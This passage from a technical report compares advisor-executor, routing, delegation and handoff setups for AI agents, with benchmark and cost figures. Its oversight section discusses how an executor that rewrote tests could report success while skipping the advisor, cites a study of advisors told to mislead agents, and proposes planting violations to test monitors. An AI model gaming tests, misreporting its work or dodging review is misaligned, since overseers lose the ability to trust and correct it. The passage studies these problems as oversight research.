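Ignored advice has no effect on the rest of the run, so it earns no lasting advantage. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four linked facts, a trained advisor raised a four-billion-parameter executor's score from 21.6% to 46.9%, while the same advisor model without training raised it only to 23.3%. Training the executor directly raised its score to 49.7%. A new advisor trained for that improved executor then brought it to 63.6%, so the gains from the two kinds of training can add up.

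The executors in this study chose when to ask for advice, and on web research and customer service tasks they followed most of it fully or in part. Similarly, in Sowietzki and colleagues' study, ignored advice was not the main cause of any failure when the orchestrator chose when to ask. Agents may be more likely to follow advice they have asked for, but the evidence is weak because the orchestrator asked less than once every two tasks and so had few chances to ignore advice.

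### When the executor is right to disregard advice

The executor can know things that the advisor doesn't. Suppose the advisor blames the login failures on time zones, but the executor opens a file after the consultation and finds that both times are already in the same zone. The executor should drop the theory and, if it consults the advisor again, preferably explain why.

Advice can also be bad on average. Polezhaev and colleagues tested Kimi K3, a large open model, as an untrained advisor, and compared it with their small trained one. The table shows success rates, with the same trained advisor in every row:

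| Task | Executor | No advice | Kimi K3 as advisor | Small trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| MuSiQue | Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 30.2% | 51.0% |
| Customer service, retail | Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3% | 59.7% | 59.1% |
| Customer service, airline | Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4% | 62.5% | 75.6% |
| Web research | Qwen3.8-27B | 48.8% | 41.8% | 44.5% |

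Kimi K3's advice helped the weakest executor and the retail agent but lowered success in the other four rows. Part of the reason is that Qwen3.8-27B without help did better than Kimi K3 on MuSiQue. A model's general reputation is a poor guide to whether its advice on a particular task is worth following. Even the trained advisor seems to have lowered success on web research, although with 64 tasks the four-point loss could be chance.

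The right advice also depended on the executor's habits. In web research, the small executor tended to stop too early and gained most from suggestions for further searches. The larger one tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence, and gained most from being told to answer. Either executor would do worse if it followed advice meant for the other.

A developer wants the executor to follow good advice and reject bad advice, so getting it to follow all advice is the wrong target. The rate of ignored advice alone can't show whether the executor is choosing well. A better test would compare pairs of matched runs, with the executor following a piece of advice in one run and rejecting it in the other.

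### A small critic on a fixed schedule

In their main experiment, Gandhi and colleagues asked whether useful mid-task review needs a strong model. They trained critics with four and eight billion parameters to guide six larger coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks the run for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem. It reports whether the agent is on track and adds a sentence or two of general guidance, without code or commands.

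Training had two stages. The critics first imitated comments by Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller one then wrote ten comments at a time, and learned to prefer the best over the worst as judged by Opus. The results for the smaller critic were:

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
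| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

With the better critic for each agent, the gains ranged from 5.6 to 16.0 points. These figures are slightly inflated because Gandhi and colleagues reported the better of the two schedules in each case.

Some of the improvement had little to do with coding advice. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted its work within the step limit in 36% of runs without a critic and 79% with the trained one. After step 100 of 150, the critic was prompted to recommend submitting. The untrained critic had the same reminder, so the difference between the last two columns, which ranges from 4 to 18 points, is a better measure of what training added.

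Review by an untrained critic can do damage. When the larger untrained critic reported an error at all, it almost always cited inadequate checking and told the agent to run a test script. In one task no such script was ready, and the agent abandoned its own corrections and submitted a corrupted file.

A critic can therefore help an agent much larger than itself. But these critics learned from Opus, so part of their judgement came from a stronger model, though only once, in advance. Opus was still the better critic. Its general guidance raised Qwen3-32B to 26.8%, but the agent and critic together cost $0.27 per task, compared with $0.03 to $0.04 for a system with the larger trained critic. Polezhaev and colleagues' advisor is better evidence that no stronger model is needed, because it learned only from whether tasks succeeded and still improved Kimi K3 by 12 points on MuSiQue.

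### How far advice is oversight

A developer may hope that the advisor will also act as a supervisor, catching steps that are wrong, forbidden or dangerous. For this to work, three things have to happen in sequence:

*chance of preventing a bad step* = *chance of a call in time* × *chance that the advisor notices* × *chance that the executor complies*

Invented values of 80%, 70% and 60% multiply to 34%, so the advisor would prevent only about a third of bad steps. Whether the advisor notices a bad step depends on what it can read and verify, and anyone investigating afterwards also needs a record. This makes five requirements, and four systems meet them to different degrees. Rubber Duck, GitHub's reviewer, uses a model from another family.

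| Requirement | Anthropic's advisor tool | ARIA | Rubber Duck | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call when needed | Executor decides | Controller decides | Main agent or user decides | Fixed schedule |
| Enough to read | Full transcript | Full transcript | Work under review and the code | Transcript, with the middle cut if too long |
| Means to check facts | None | None | Can open files | None |
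| Power to stop the work | None | Can only allow one more revision | None | None |
| A readable record | Depends on the advisor model | Yes | User sees a summary | Yes |

An executor that chooses when to call the advisor may not call it when needed. This matters most if the executor has rewritten the tests to make them pass, because it can then report success without consulting the advisor. A written rule requiring the call doesn't fully solve the problem, since the executor can ignore it. As stronger options, developers can force a call in a request where the model allows it, have the program consult the advisor before every delivery, or set the timing of calls with an outside controller or a fixed schedule.

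Calling the advisor just before delivery is too late to prevent a step that nobody can undo. If the executor deletes customer records halfway through, the advisor can only report the loss at the final check. Anthropic's mandatory rule requires a call before the first change but doesn't cover later ones. The developer's program would have to hold back each dangerous action until the advisor has reviewed it.

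The advisor needs to see enough of the executor's work to catch its mistakes. Anthropic's tool does this well because the server builds the advisor's prompt, so the executor can't leave out a command that would reflect badly on it. But if the agent program has already replaced early steps with a summary, the advisor sees only the summary of those steps. The reviewers in Yang and colleagues' system see only the user's latest request, the executor's memo and the last tool result. They depend heavily on the executor's account of what it has established, which is adequate for quick technical review but makes for poor oversight.

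An advisor without tools can check a claim against the transcript. If the executor says all tests pass but ran only one, the advisor can notice. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes a reviewer that can also read the code files but not change them. In one of GitHub's examples, the new code no longer stored a value that three other files needed. A reviewer can confirm such a conflict by opening those files, while an advisor without tools can only suspect it unless the executor has already read them.

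None of the four reviewers can halt the executor. Rubber Duck marks some problems as "blocking", and the trained critic can call for critical intervention, but the executor decides what to do in both cases. A developer could write a program that reads these fixed labels and pauses the task so a person can look at it, but the program couldn't read encrypted advice. The reviewer would also need to be reliable, because a poor one would interrupt many sound runs.

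Checking whether the executor followed advice requires a readable record of that advice. Sowietzki and colleagues could identify ignored advice only because they could read it. Developers can't audit encrypted advice, and Rubber Duck's user normally sees a summary of the critique written by the main agent, the same agent whose work is being critiqued.

### Dishonest and unsafe steps

Almost all the evidence on advisors concerns task success. Benchmarks measure whether the final tests pass, so an advisor gets no credit for catching an executor that lied about its work or broke a rule. A brief literature search found no published test of whether advisors catch dishonest or unsafe steps by the executor. GitHub's launch examples are all ordinary coding errors, such as a scheduler that would have exited without running any jobs.

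Gandhi and colleagues came closest. Their critic's 12 categories include breaking the task's constraints and inventing tool results, either of which could involve dishonesty. But they measured how closely the trained critic's labels matched those of Opus, and both models could miss the same violation. They didn't plant violations to see how many the critic found.

*Under the Influence* (2026) studied dishonest advisors. Its agents browsed websites, merged code and shopped online while an advisor model sent them a suggestion at every step. The advisor knew the best choice and was told either to recommend it or to steer the agent away from it. The experiment concerns the executor's vigilance against bad advice. The need for that vigilance is another reason not to train executors to obey all advice.

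Researchers could test the advisor directly by planting violations in some runs, such as an executor rewriting failing tests, and leaving matched runs without violations. They would have to count how often the executor calls the advisor after the violation, how often the advisor objects, whether the executor then fixes the violation, and how often the advisor raises a false alarm. If 5 of 100 runs contain a violation, an advisor that catches 80% of violations but objects to 10% of the other runs raises four correct alarms and nine or ten false ones.

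## Measured gains and costs

Anthropic published its first advisor results with the tool's release in April 2026. Opus 4.6 was the advisor in all of them, and the executor was either Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Anthropic gave full scores for Haiku but only the gain for Sonnet, which was 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. Sonnet's scores in the table come from *Advisor-Executor Dynamic Delivers Adaptive Planning*, a short summary of the tool.

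| Benchmark | Executor | Alone | With advisor | Other changes in the advisor run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 74.8% | Reasoning off, coding instructions added |
| BrowseComp | Sonnet 4.6 | 58.1% | 60.4% | Coding instructions added |
| BrowseComp | Haiku 4.5 | 19.7% | 41.2% | None listed |

The first row is the hardest to interpret. Part of the 11.9% saving in cost per task may come from turning off Sonnet's reasoning. That change probably also lowered Sonnet's success rate, so the advice may have improved quality by more than the 2.7 points measured. A run of Sonnet alone with reasoning off would settle this, but Anthropic didn't list one. The added instructions matter less because most of them concern the advisor itself, though the instruction to look around before writing could help even without an advisor.

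The Terminal-Bench comparison is cleaner because Sonnet had its reasoning off both with and without the advisor, and the advisor run didn't use the coding instructions. Anthropic reported that Sonnet still scored higher and cost less per task with the advisor than alone. Compared with the 11.9% figure, this is better evidence that advice can shorten a run enough to cover its own cost.

The gains also differ in reliability. Haiku's 21.5-point gain on BrowseComp amounts to about 272 of 1,266 questions, far more than chance could explain. Sonnet's 2.3-point gain on the same test is 29 questions, with one attempt at each, and chance often produces a two-point difference in a test that size. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Sonnet's gain is about eight of 300 problems, but Anthropic averaged it over five trials.

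Haiku with the advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone on BrowseComp and cost 85% less. If Sonnet costs $1.00 per question, each correct answer costs $1.72 with Sonnet and about $0.36 with Haiku and the advisor. That is a bargain only where wrong answers do little harm or are easy to spot, because Haiku with the advisor got 59% of the questions wrong. Anthropic listed no run with Opus alone, so nobody can calculate from these results how much of the gap between Haiku and Opus the advice closed.

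### Sonnet 5 with Fable 5

For the July 2026 test on SWE-bench Pro, the approximate chart readings given earlier were 75.5% for Sonnet 5 at $0.75 per task, 84% for the pair at $1.43, and 91% for Fable 5 at $2.24. By these readings, the pair achieved 92% of Fable 5's score at 64% of its cost. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* is consistent with this, reporting that the pair came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. The readings for Sonnet 5 alone can't be checked this way.

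If all three points hold, the pair's excess recovery is only about 0.09, as calculated earlier. Randomly sending 55% of the tasks to Fable 5 would reach the same 84% for $1.57 per task, so the advisor saves 14 cents per task. Adding the advisor costs $0.68 more per task and solves 8.5 more tasks in 100, or $8.00 for each additional task solved. Moving from the pair to Fable 5 alone costs $11.57 for each further task solved. A company that loses $50 from every failed repair would therefore save money by using Fable 5 for every task.

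The extra 68 cents is a lot for about one call per task. Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* (2026) lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A typical output of 1,600 tokens would cost 8 cents, and the remaining 60 cents would buy 60,000 input tokens. Either the average call came well into the task, or Sonnet did more work after receiving the advice. In the first case, input makes up 88% of the call's price. Mane cites the cloud-cost company Vantage for a similar input share, 85%, across whole agent sessions.

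### Newer prices favour the strong model alone

Anthropic has since cut Fable's prices. Ordinary input and output cost 20% less with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5, and rereading a stored prompt costs 80% less, at $0.20 per million tokens instead of the $1.00 that Martin gives for Fable 5. The larger cut greatly benefits a model working alone, because it rereads its transcript at every turn. It makes little difference for an advisor called once or twice, which has little or nothing stored to reread.

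The invented 40-turn task from the cost section shows the effect. The executor is Sonnet 5 at its list price, with two calls to the advisor:

| Strong model | Sonnet 5 with two calls | Strong model alone | Pair's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $1.83 | $3.36 | 55% |
| Fable 5.1 | $1.83 | $2.19 | 84% |
| Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $1.75 | 91% |

With Fable 5, the pair costs a little over half as much as the strong model alone. With Fable 5.2, it saves only 15 cents and would presumably solve fewer tasks. The result still depends on the number of turns and how much each model writes, but a developer probably won't get July's 63% from today's models.

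The strong model can also be run at lower effort, which costs less. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark from the company behind the Cursor editor, Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. In the same article that promotes the July result, Anthropic recommends starting by default with the most capable generally available model and adjusting its effort. Neither the April announcement nor the July chart includes a run with the strong model at low effort.

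*Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) lists the current general-purpose models as Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The April and July tests included none of these models. A brief search found no published advisor results for them, or for pairs built from GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

### Plans for GitHub issues

Independent evidence on coding comes from *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (Gandhi, Naik and colleagues, 2025), which tested many ways of combining a strong and a weak model on 300 software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. A search step picked up to five relevant files, and a model read them and wrote a change to the code. If the change didn't follow the required format, a model tried again. The system wasn't an agent, and the tests ran only during the final grading.

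One of the strategies resembles an opening consultation. The strong model reads the problem and the files, explains where the fault lies and how to repair it, and writes no code. The weak model then writes the change with this plan in its prompt. The last three columns of the table apply the report's measures to the published scores and costs:

| Weak model | Planner | Weak alone | With plan | Planner alone | PGR | Cost share | Excess recovery |
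|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini | 15.3% | 29.3% | 45.3% | 47% | 87% | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | 15.3% | 22.7% | 33.7% | 40% | 47% | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | o3-mini | 4.7% | 8.3% | 33.7% | 13% | 48% | −0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | o3-mini | 14.3% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 41% | 50% | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | o3-mini | 20.3% | 25.3% | 33.7% | 37% | 55% | −0.18 |

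The plans raised success in all five pairs, but each time they were worse value than randomly mixing the two models, because they were expensive to write. One attempt by o3-mini at every problem cost $21.28 in total, and having it write plans for GPT-4o-mini added $19.65 to that model's bill. A strong model has to work out the repair before it can describe it, and here the repair was the entire task. In a 40-turn agent task, by contrast, the executor can take over dozens of routine steps after the plan. Anthropic similarly calls its advisor a weaker fit for single-turn questions.

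Advice still solved more problems than repeated attempts by the weak model. Gandhi, Naik and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini produce about 16 answers per problem, at a total cost of $35.31. Even if the best answer had been picked every time, the model would have solved only 21.7% of the problems. With a plan from o4-mini, it solved 29.3% for $29.68. General advice, in the form of project summaries and lists of common questions about the project, didn't consistently help the weak models, probably because it contained too little about the fault at hand.

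The study's best-known result, equal performance at 40% lower cost, comes from a different division of work, in which the strong model wrote the first version of the change and the weak model only repaired its format if necessary. With o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, this solved 33.0% of the problems for $27.74, while o3-mini alone solved 33.7% for $46.22. Much of the saving came from o3-mini's trouble with the format, because of which it averaged 1.83 tries per problem when working alone. Its successor, o4-mini, averaged 1.32. With o4-mini as the strong model and GPT-4o-mini as the weak one, the same strategy saved 24% but lost 3.7 percentage points in performance.

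The newer o4-mini alone solved 45.3% of the problems for $33.33, less than o3-mini alone cost. No combination with o3-mini came close to that score, regardless of cost.

### Better instructions or a second model

Developers who add a stronger model often rewrite the cheaper model's instructions at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) illustrates this problem with an experiment on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's typical failures and reported inference costs and success on held-out tasks for three budget settings. In one configuration, the system also routed difficult situations to a larger model.

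The cheap models had adapted instructions throughout, and only one configuration included the larger model, which took over difficult situations instead of advising on them. The 7% in the title therefore doesn't measure what escalation saves. Running the same adapted instructions with and without escalation would isolate the larger model's contribution. Nambiar's costs also leave out developer time, and his method needs some way to tell successful runs from failed ones. The cost of the developer's time soon becomes negligible for a bank with thousands of similar requests a day, but it could exceed the whole inference bill for a few hundred varied tasks.

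Martin describes a case in which adding instructions brought a cheaper model up to a stronger model's accuracy without any consultation. On a customer-support benchmark, Opus 5 at low effort handled 98.9% of the training tickets correctly at 2.6 cents per ticket, while Sonnet 5 at low effort handled 88.9% at 1 cent. Claude then read the tickets Sonnet had failed and added rules to the prompt about where to send requests and how to apply the refund limit. With those rules, Sonnet handled 98.9% correctly at the same cost as before.

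The rules came from failures on those same tickets, so that figure overstates how well the method works. On 14 tickets not used in the search, the final version scored 90.5% at about a fifth of the cost of the original setup with Opus 4.8, which scored 78.6%. Fourteen tickets is a very small sample, but the approach makes sense because Claude studied the mistakes once and Sonnet could use the resulting advice on every later ticket.

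Standing rules like these can't diagnose a bug that nobody has seen before, but they do change the baseline. A developer should improve the executor's instructions before measuring what an advisor adds. Otherwise, the developer may be paying for some calls that repeat advice that belongs in the prompt.

### Why gains shrink as the executor improves

According to Anthropic's documentation, an advisor helps less as the executor's own capability approaches the advisor's. The April results show this on one benchmark, BrowseComp, where Haiku gained 21.5 points and Sonnet gained 2.3 with Opus 4.6 advising both.

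A simple formula separates the causes. Let *S* be the executor's success rate alone, *r* the share of its failures that advice repairs, and *h* the share of its successes that advice spoils:

*gain* = (1 − *S*) · *r* − *S* · *h*

Sonnet gained less from the advisor than Haiku did, only partly because it had fewer failures to fix. Without the advisor, Haiku failed on 80.3% of the questions, and its net gain equals 27% of those failures. Sonnet failed on 41.9%, so the same rate would have raised its score by 11 points. It actually gained about 2 points, or 5% of its failures.

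Sonnet's remaining failures must have been harder to fix, or its different settings held it back. The first explanation is plausible, since Sonnet probably already answers the questions that need only a better search idea. Opus may also be unable to answer the questions Sonnet still gets wrong, especially when Opus can't search. Two models of similar ability from the same company are likely to fail on many of the same tasks.

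The last term of the formula grows as the executor improves. Suppose advice repairs 10% of failures and spoils 2% of successes. An executor that solves 60% of its tasks gains 4.0 − 1.2 = 2.8 points. One that solves 90% gains 1.0 point and loses 1.8, a net loss of 0.8. Polezhaev and colleagues measured losses of this kind when they used Kimi K3 as an untrained advisor.

A call to the advisor costs the same however much it helps. If advice costs 30 cents per task, each additional solved task costs $1.50 when advice raises the solve rate by 20 percentage points, and $15 when it raises it by two.

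In some current pairs, the advisor scores barely higher than the model it advises. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench at $8.23 per task, and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. Opus 5 could gain only half a percentage point from Fable 5's advice if Fable 5's score were the limit, but it could gain more because models with equal scores may fail on different tasks. GitHub gives this reason for using a reviewer from another company, and it is the best reason to pay for advice from a model that is no stronger overall.

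The gap also depends on the task. Fronset's *When to Escalate From the Small Model* (2026), a vendor's benchmark report, found that Haiku 5.5 tied with Opus 5.5 on matching capabilities to categories. On writing promotional messages, Haiku scored 7.76 out of 10, below Fronset's minimum of 8.0, while Sonnet 5.5 passed. A company that uses Haiku for both tasks has reason to consider an advisor only for the promotional messages.

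A very large gap between advisor and executor can also be a problem. In the tests by Gandhi, Naik and colleagues, plans from o3-mini raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 3.7 points, the 14-billion model by 8.0 and the 32-billion model by 5.0. The smallest model gained least, although it had the most room to improve. Even with a plan, it produced a correctly formatted change for only 52% of the problems, so it often failed to make use of good advice. The gains differ by four to 13 problems out of 300, and chance may explain some of that, but Cognition had the same experience with SWE-1.5. An advisor seems to help most when the executor can carry out the advice but still fails often without it.

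### Worn-out benchmarks

Quoting a pair's result as a share of the strong model's score makes the pair look better on an easier benchmark, regardless of how much the advice helps. A benchmark is therefore less useful for this comparison once the best models solve nearly all of it. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Launch* gives Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Verified as 95.0%, which leaves 25 of 500 tasks unsolved. An executor that solved 90% of the tasks alone would already have about 95% of Fable 5's score, a higher share than the July pair reached on SWE-bench Pro. If the same two models scored 40% and 70% on a harder benchmark, the executor alone would have only 57% of Fable 5's score.

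Using PGR avoids that mistake but, as shown earlier, chance can change it a lot when the two models' scores are only five points apart. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but they don't add tasks on which the executor fails and the advisor succeeds.

Benchmarks can also mismeasure the value of advice when their solutions appear in training data. If both models were trained on the solutions, the executor can reproduce a fix that it would need advice to find in a company's private code, so the benchmark understates the value of advice. If only the advisor has memorized the solution, the benchmark overstates that value, because the advisor passes on an answer it couldn't have worked out from the transcript.

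Scores on SWE-bench Pro are also nearing the maximum, with Fable 5 at about 91% in the July chart. Newer benchmarks leave more room to measure a gain. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting completed 43.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 26.2% in AutomationBench, a test of computer automation from the software company Zapier.

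## Other ways to divide the work

The main difference between the advisor arrangement and its rivals is which model holds the transcript and drives the task. That model chooses what to read, what to change and when to stop. With an advisor, the cheap model does this from start to finish. The alternatives are:

| Arrangement | Model that drives the task |
|---|---|
| Router | Either model, chosen before the work starts |
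| Cascade | The cheap model, then the strong one if the result looks poor |
| Delegation | The strong model, which gives parts of the work to cheaper ones |
| Handoff | The strong model at first, then the cheap one |
| Lower effort | The strong model alone, with less reasoning |

### One model for the whole task

Sowietzki and colleagues compared ARIA with three earlier methods, using the same two Gemini models:

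- RouteLLM is a router trained on preference data.
- FrugalGPT is a cascade in which a scorer rates the cheap model's results, and the strong model does the low-scoring tasks again.
- AutoMix is a cascade in which the cheap model checks its own work.

| Method | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | 30.0%, $25.03 | 28.0%, $21.66 | 88.3%, $9.61 |
| FrugalGPT | 31.3%, $22.61 | 22.0%, $11.10 | 78.3%, $7.02 |
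| AutoMix | 52.0%, $59.68 | 22.0%, $16.51 | 97.5%, $24.98 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |

On SWE-bench, RouteLLM cost more than ARIA and solved 18 percentage points fewer tasks. Sending tasks to the strong model at random would have solved about 35% of them for the same money, so the router's choices were no better than chance. RouteLLM did much better on τ²-bench, where its excess recovery was 0.35, possibly because it is easier to tell what work a task will require from a customer's complaint than from a bug report.

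AutoMix's costs suggest that the cheap model judged its own work badly. Running both models on every SWE-bench task would cost $57.38, and AutoMix cost slightly more, so the strong model probably repeated nearly all the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, AutoMix cost only $6.75 more than the cheap model alone. That is enough for the strong model to repeat about a tenth of the tasks, although the cheap model fails almost four-fifths of them.

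GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* describes a newer product that chooses a workflow as well as a model for each request. The workflow can be a single model, a cascade, or a draft that a critic from another model family reviews once. GitHub estimates that the product cost 67% less than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, with a success rate 4.9 points higher. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, it cost 36% less and scored 1.5 points lower. GitHub tuned the selection rules on these same benchmarks and reported the best configuration, so savings on new work may be smaller. For now, GitHub recommends the product for well-defined tasks that fit in one prompt.

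### Judging difficulty from the opening request

A user who writes "the login tests fail" may need a one-line fix or a redesign of the whole login system. *SWE-Router* (2026) points out that coding requests often leave out the file structure, the errors and how much searching the task needs, but the first few turns of the task reveal them.

The type of work can also change during a session. In a panel discussion summarised in AI Engineer's *The State of Model Routing* (2026), Cognition's Walden Yan described a session that starts with a question about how some code works, moves on to a new feature, and ends with debugging. A model chosen to answer the question may be a poor choice for the debugging.

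Waiting for the first signs of trouble doesn't fully solve this. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that a model's uncertainty early in a long research task predicts failure poorly, because agents often switch to another line of search. SWE-Router lets the cheap model do part of its run, then decides whether it should continue or the strong model should start over.

Starting again sounds wasteful, but it can cost less than continuing. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had Opus 4.7 take over SWE-bench Verified tasks from Haiku 4.5 at seven different points. The averages were:

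| Arrangement | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 60.7% | $0.40 |
| Opus alone | 79.2% | $0.72 |
| Opus continues with Haiku's transcript and edits | 69.2% | $1.61 |
| Opus continues with Haiku's edits only | 72.4% | $0.81 |
| Opus starts again | 79.2% | $0.90 |

The last row includes the cost of Haiku's abandoned work and assumes that Opus then succeeds as often as it does alone. With a pair of GPT models, continuing from the full transcript was cheaper than using the strong model alone but solved 67.5% of the tasks, compared with 83.7% for the strong model. Removing the transcript raised the success rate to 79.7%.

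Reading a weak model's transcript therefore seems to lead a strong model to repeat the weak model's mistakes. An advisor reads the same kind of transcript, so its advice could repeat those mistakes too, although Ganz and colleagues didn't test this. The advisor still has a cost advantage over a strong model that takes over the task, because it reads the transcript once per consultation instead of at every remaining turn.

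### The strong model in charge

With delegation, the cheap model no longer has to recognise when a task is too hard for it. Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, tested this arrangement with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in charge and a small open model as its helper. A short instruction told Sol to delegate finding code, reproducing bugs and running tests, but to make all changes itself. Each helper had to report back in at most 150 words. The results on 50 DeepSWE tasks were:

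| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost of Sol per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sol alone | 29 | $2.11 |
| Sol with a 27-billion-parameter helper | 29 | $0.70 |
| Sol with a 2-billion-parameter helper | 30 | $0.71 |
| Sol with helpers that also run on Sol | 34 | about $1.27 |

The larger helper cut Sol's cost by 67%. Running that helper through a provider instead of on the user's own hardware would add about 10 cents per task. Working alone, one helper solved five of 30 DeepSWE tasks and the other solved none, so neither would have made a useful executor.

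By the measures used for ARIA, the pair with the larger helper closed the whole performance gap at a cost share of at most 38%. Its excess recovery is therefore at least 0.62, compared with ARIA's 0.37 on SWE-bench, though the tasks and models were different. However, much of the saving came from the instruction. When Sol followed the instruction with helpers that also ran on Sol, the cost fell by 40%. Using the cheap helper instead cut the remaining cost by about 36%, after counting the helper's own price.

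The instruction also kept quality from dropping. Without it, Sol solved only 22 tasks with the smaller helper, probably because it handed over work that was too hard for the helper.

The saving depends on how much routine work the strong model would otherwise do. Across three coding benchmarks, tasks that took Sol fewer than 25 calls on its own cost about 60% as much with delegation, and one in nine of them cost more. Tasks that took over 200 calls cost about a quarter as much. Opus 5.5 plans first and needs far fewer turns, and with it in charge, the cost on DeepSWE fell only to 69% of the cost without delegation. Delegation also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

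Delegating the coding itself is riskier. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) had Opus 5.5 pass whole implementations to small models running on a laptop. On one set of small programming tasks, Opus succeeded in all 45 runs when it worked alone, in 12 of 45 when it delegated to one small model, and in none of 45 when it delegated to another. Delegating to the first model also used more Opus tokens per success than having Opus write the code. Jain's strict format rules caused some of these failures, since 19 of 36 programs rejected for renamed parameters would have passed the tests.

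In Anthropic's manager pattern, Fable 5 plans the work and distributes it among several Sonnet 5 workers. In Anthropic's tests, The Decoder reports, this achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Anthropic's advisor pair reached 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost, but on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, so the two results don't show which arrangement is better. Web research tasks like those in BrowseComp suit a manager because workers can search for different facts at the same time without knowing much about each other's progress. The 46% figure predates the price cuts that made Fable cheaper to run alone.

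### Separate cached transcripts

Cognition's Devin Fusion gives the strong model one permanent helper, the "sidekick". In Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026), Fusion scores 63.2 on FrontierCode at $1.43 per task, while Fable 5.1 alone scores 63.6 at $2.68. Cognition sells Devin and runs the benchmark, so the 47% saving needs independent confirmation.

Fusion keeps a separate transcript for each model, and both stay in the prompt cache. In a typical FrontierCode task, Fable 5.1 rereads about 3 million cached tokens, which costs $0.77 instead of $30 at the ordinary input price. Unlike an uncached advisor or a newly started helper, the sidekick already has its earlier work cached, so the main model only has to send it the next job.

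The saving disappears if the sidekick sends the main model everything it reads, because the user then pays for both models to process the same files. In the panel discussion that AI Engineer summarises, Yan said that Fusion's main model gets only selected information, such as file names and a short account of the work.

Yan also described a way to supervise the sidekick regularly at little extra cost. The main model's cached prompt expires after five minutes unless a call renews it, and the same call can check whether the sidekick is making progress. In the advisor arrangement, no strong model monitors the work between consultations.

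In Cognition's examples, which ZenML summarises, having the sidekick run a slow test suite during a code update cut the cost by 62% without affecting quality. Delegating the removal of a software library from many files saved 32%. But quality fell on a complex web feature when the main model delegated decisions that needed careful judgement.

### A handoff after planning

In a one-way handoff, the strong model does the difficult part and leaves the rest of the task to the cheap one. When Ganz and colleagues had Opus start and Haiku finish, the pair solved 65.6% of the tasks at $0.51 each. On the same tasks, Haiku alone solved 54.6% at $0.41 and Opus alone solved 75.8% at $0.85. The handoff closed about half the gap between them for roughly a fifth of the extra cost. Haiku did worse without Opus's transcript, whereas Opus did better without Haiku's when it was the one taking over. The GPT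 pair closed 79% of the gap for 86% of the extra cost, slightly worse than randomly mixing the two models.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small detector to choose when one model should hand the task to another. Across 11 pairs of models, this cut costs by an average of 65.9% while largely preserving success, although the figure counts models that can run locally as free.

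They identified three signs that a cheap model can take over:

- A working draft or another substantial piece of the solution exists.
- Running or testing it has produced useful feedback.
- The remaining work is narrow, such as a specific repair or a final check.

In one task, the strong model handed over a file compressor that didn't work yet, but it had traced the fault to how the program encoded the sign of a number. The cheap model rewrote the encoder and succeeded. When the cheap model took over before the strong model had found the fault, it failed. Handing over only a plan may therefore not be enough.

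Like cheaper models deciding when to ask for advice, strong models don't reliably judge when to hand over the work. When Li and colleagues described the signs that it was time to hand over in a prompt and let the strong model decide, Kimi K3 never handed over in 113 tasks and GLM-5.3 did so in six. GPT-5.6 Sol handed over every time, but success fell from 68.1% to 62.8%.

*The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports a test by one firm, Workloft, of handing jobs from Opus 4.8 to a cheaper model. The firm replayed 20 of its logged jobs and calculated that the handoff would have cut their cost by only 2.5% to 3.6%. A safety rule returned the job to Opus whenever a hard step appeared, which happened in every job. Leaving all the later steps to the cheaper model would have saved 43% to 62%, but 38% of those steps counted as hard.

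Of the 334 steps counted as hard, 178 qualified only because the agent opened or found a new file, which is work that Delegent gives to a model with two billion parameters. The cheap model also never ran on these jobs. This matters because, as *The Replay Gap* (2026) explains, a different model would take different actions and get different results, so the rest of the logged run might never have happened. The test is a useful warning that hard steps can continue to the end of a job, but it can't show how often the cheap model would have failed on them.

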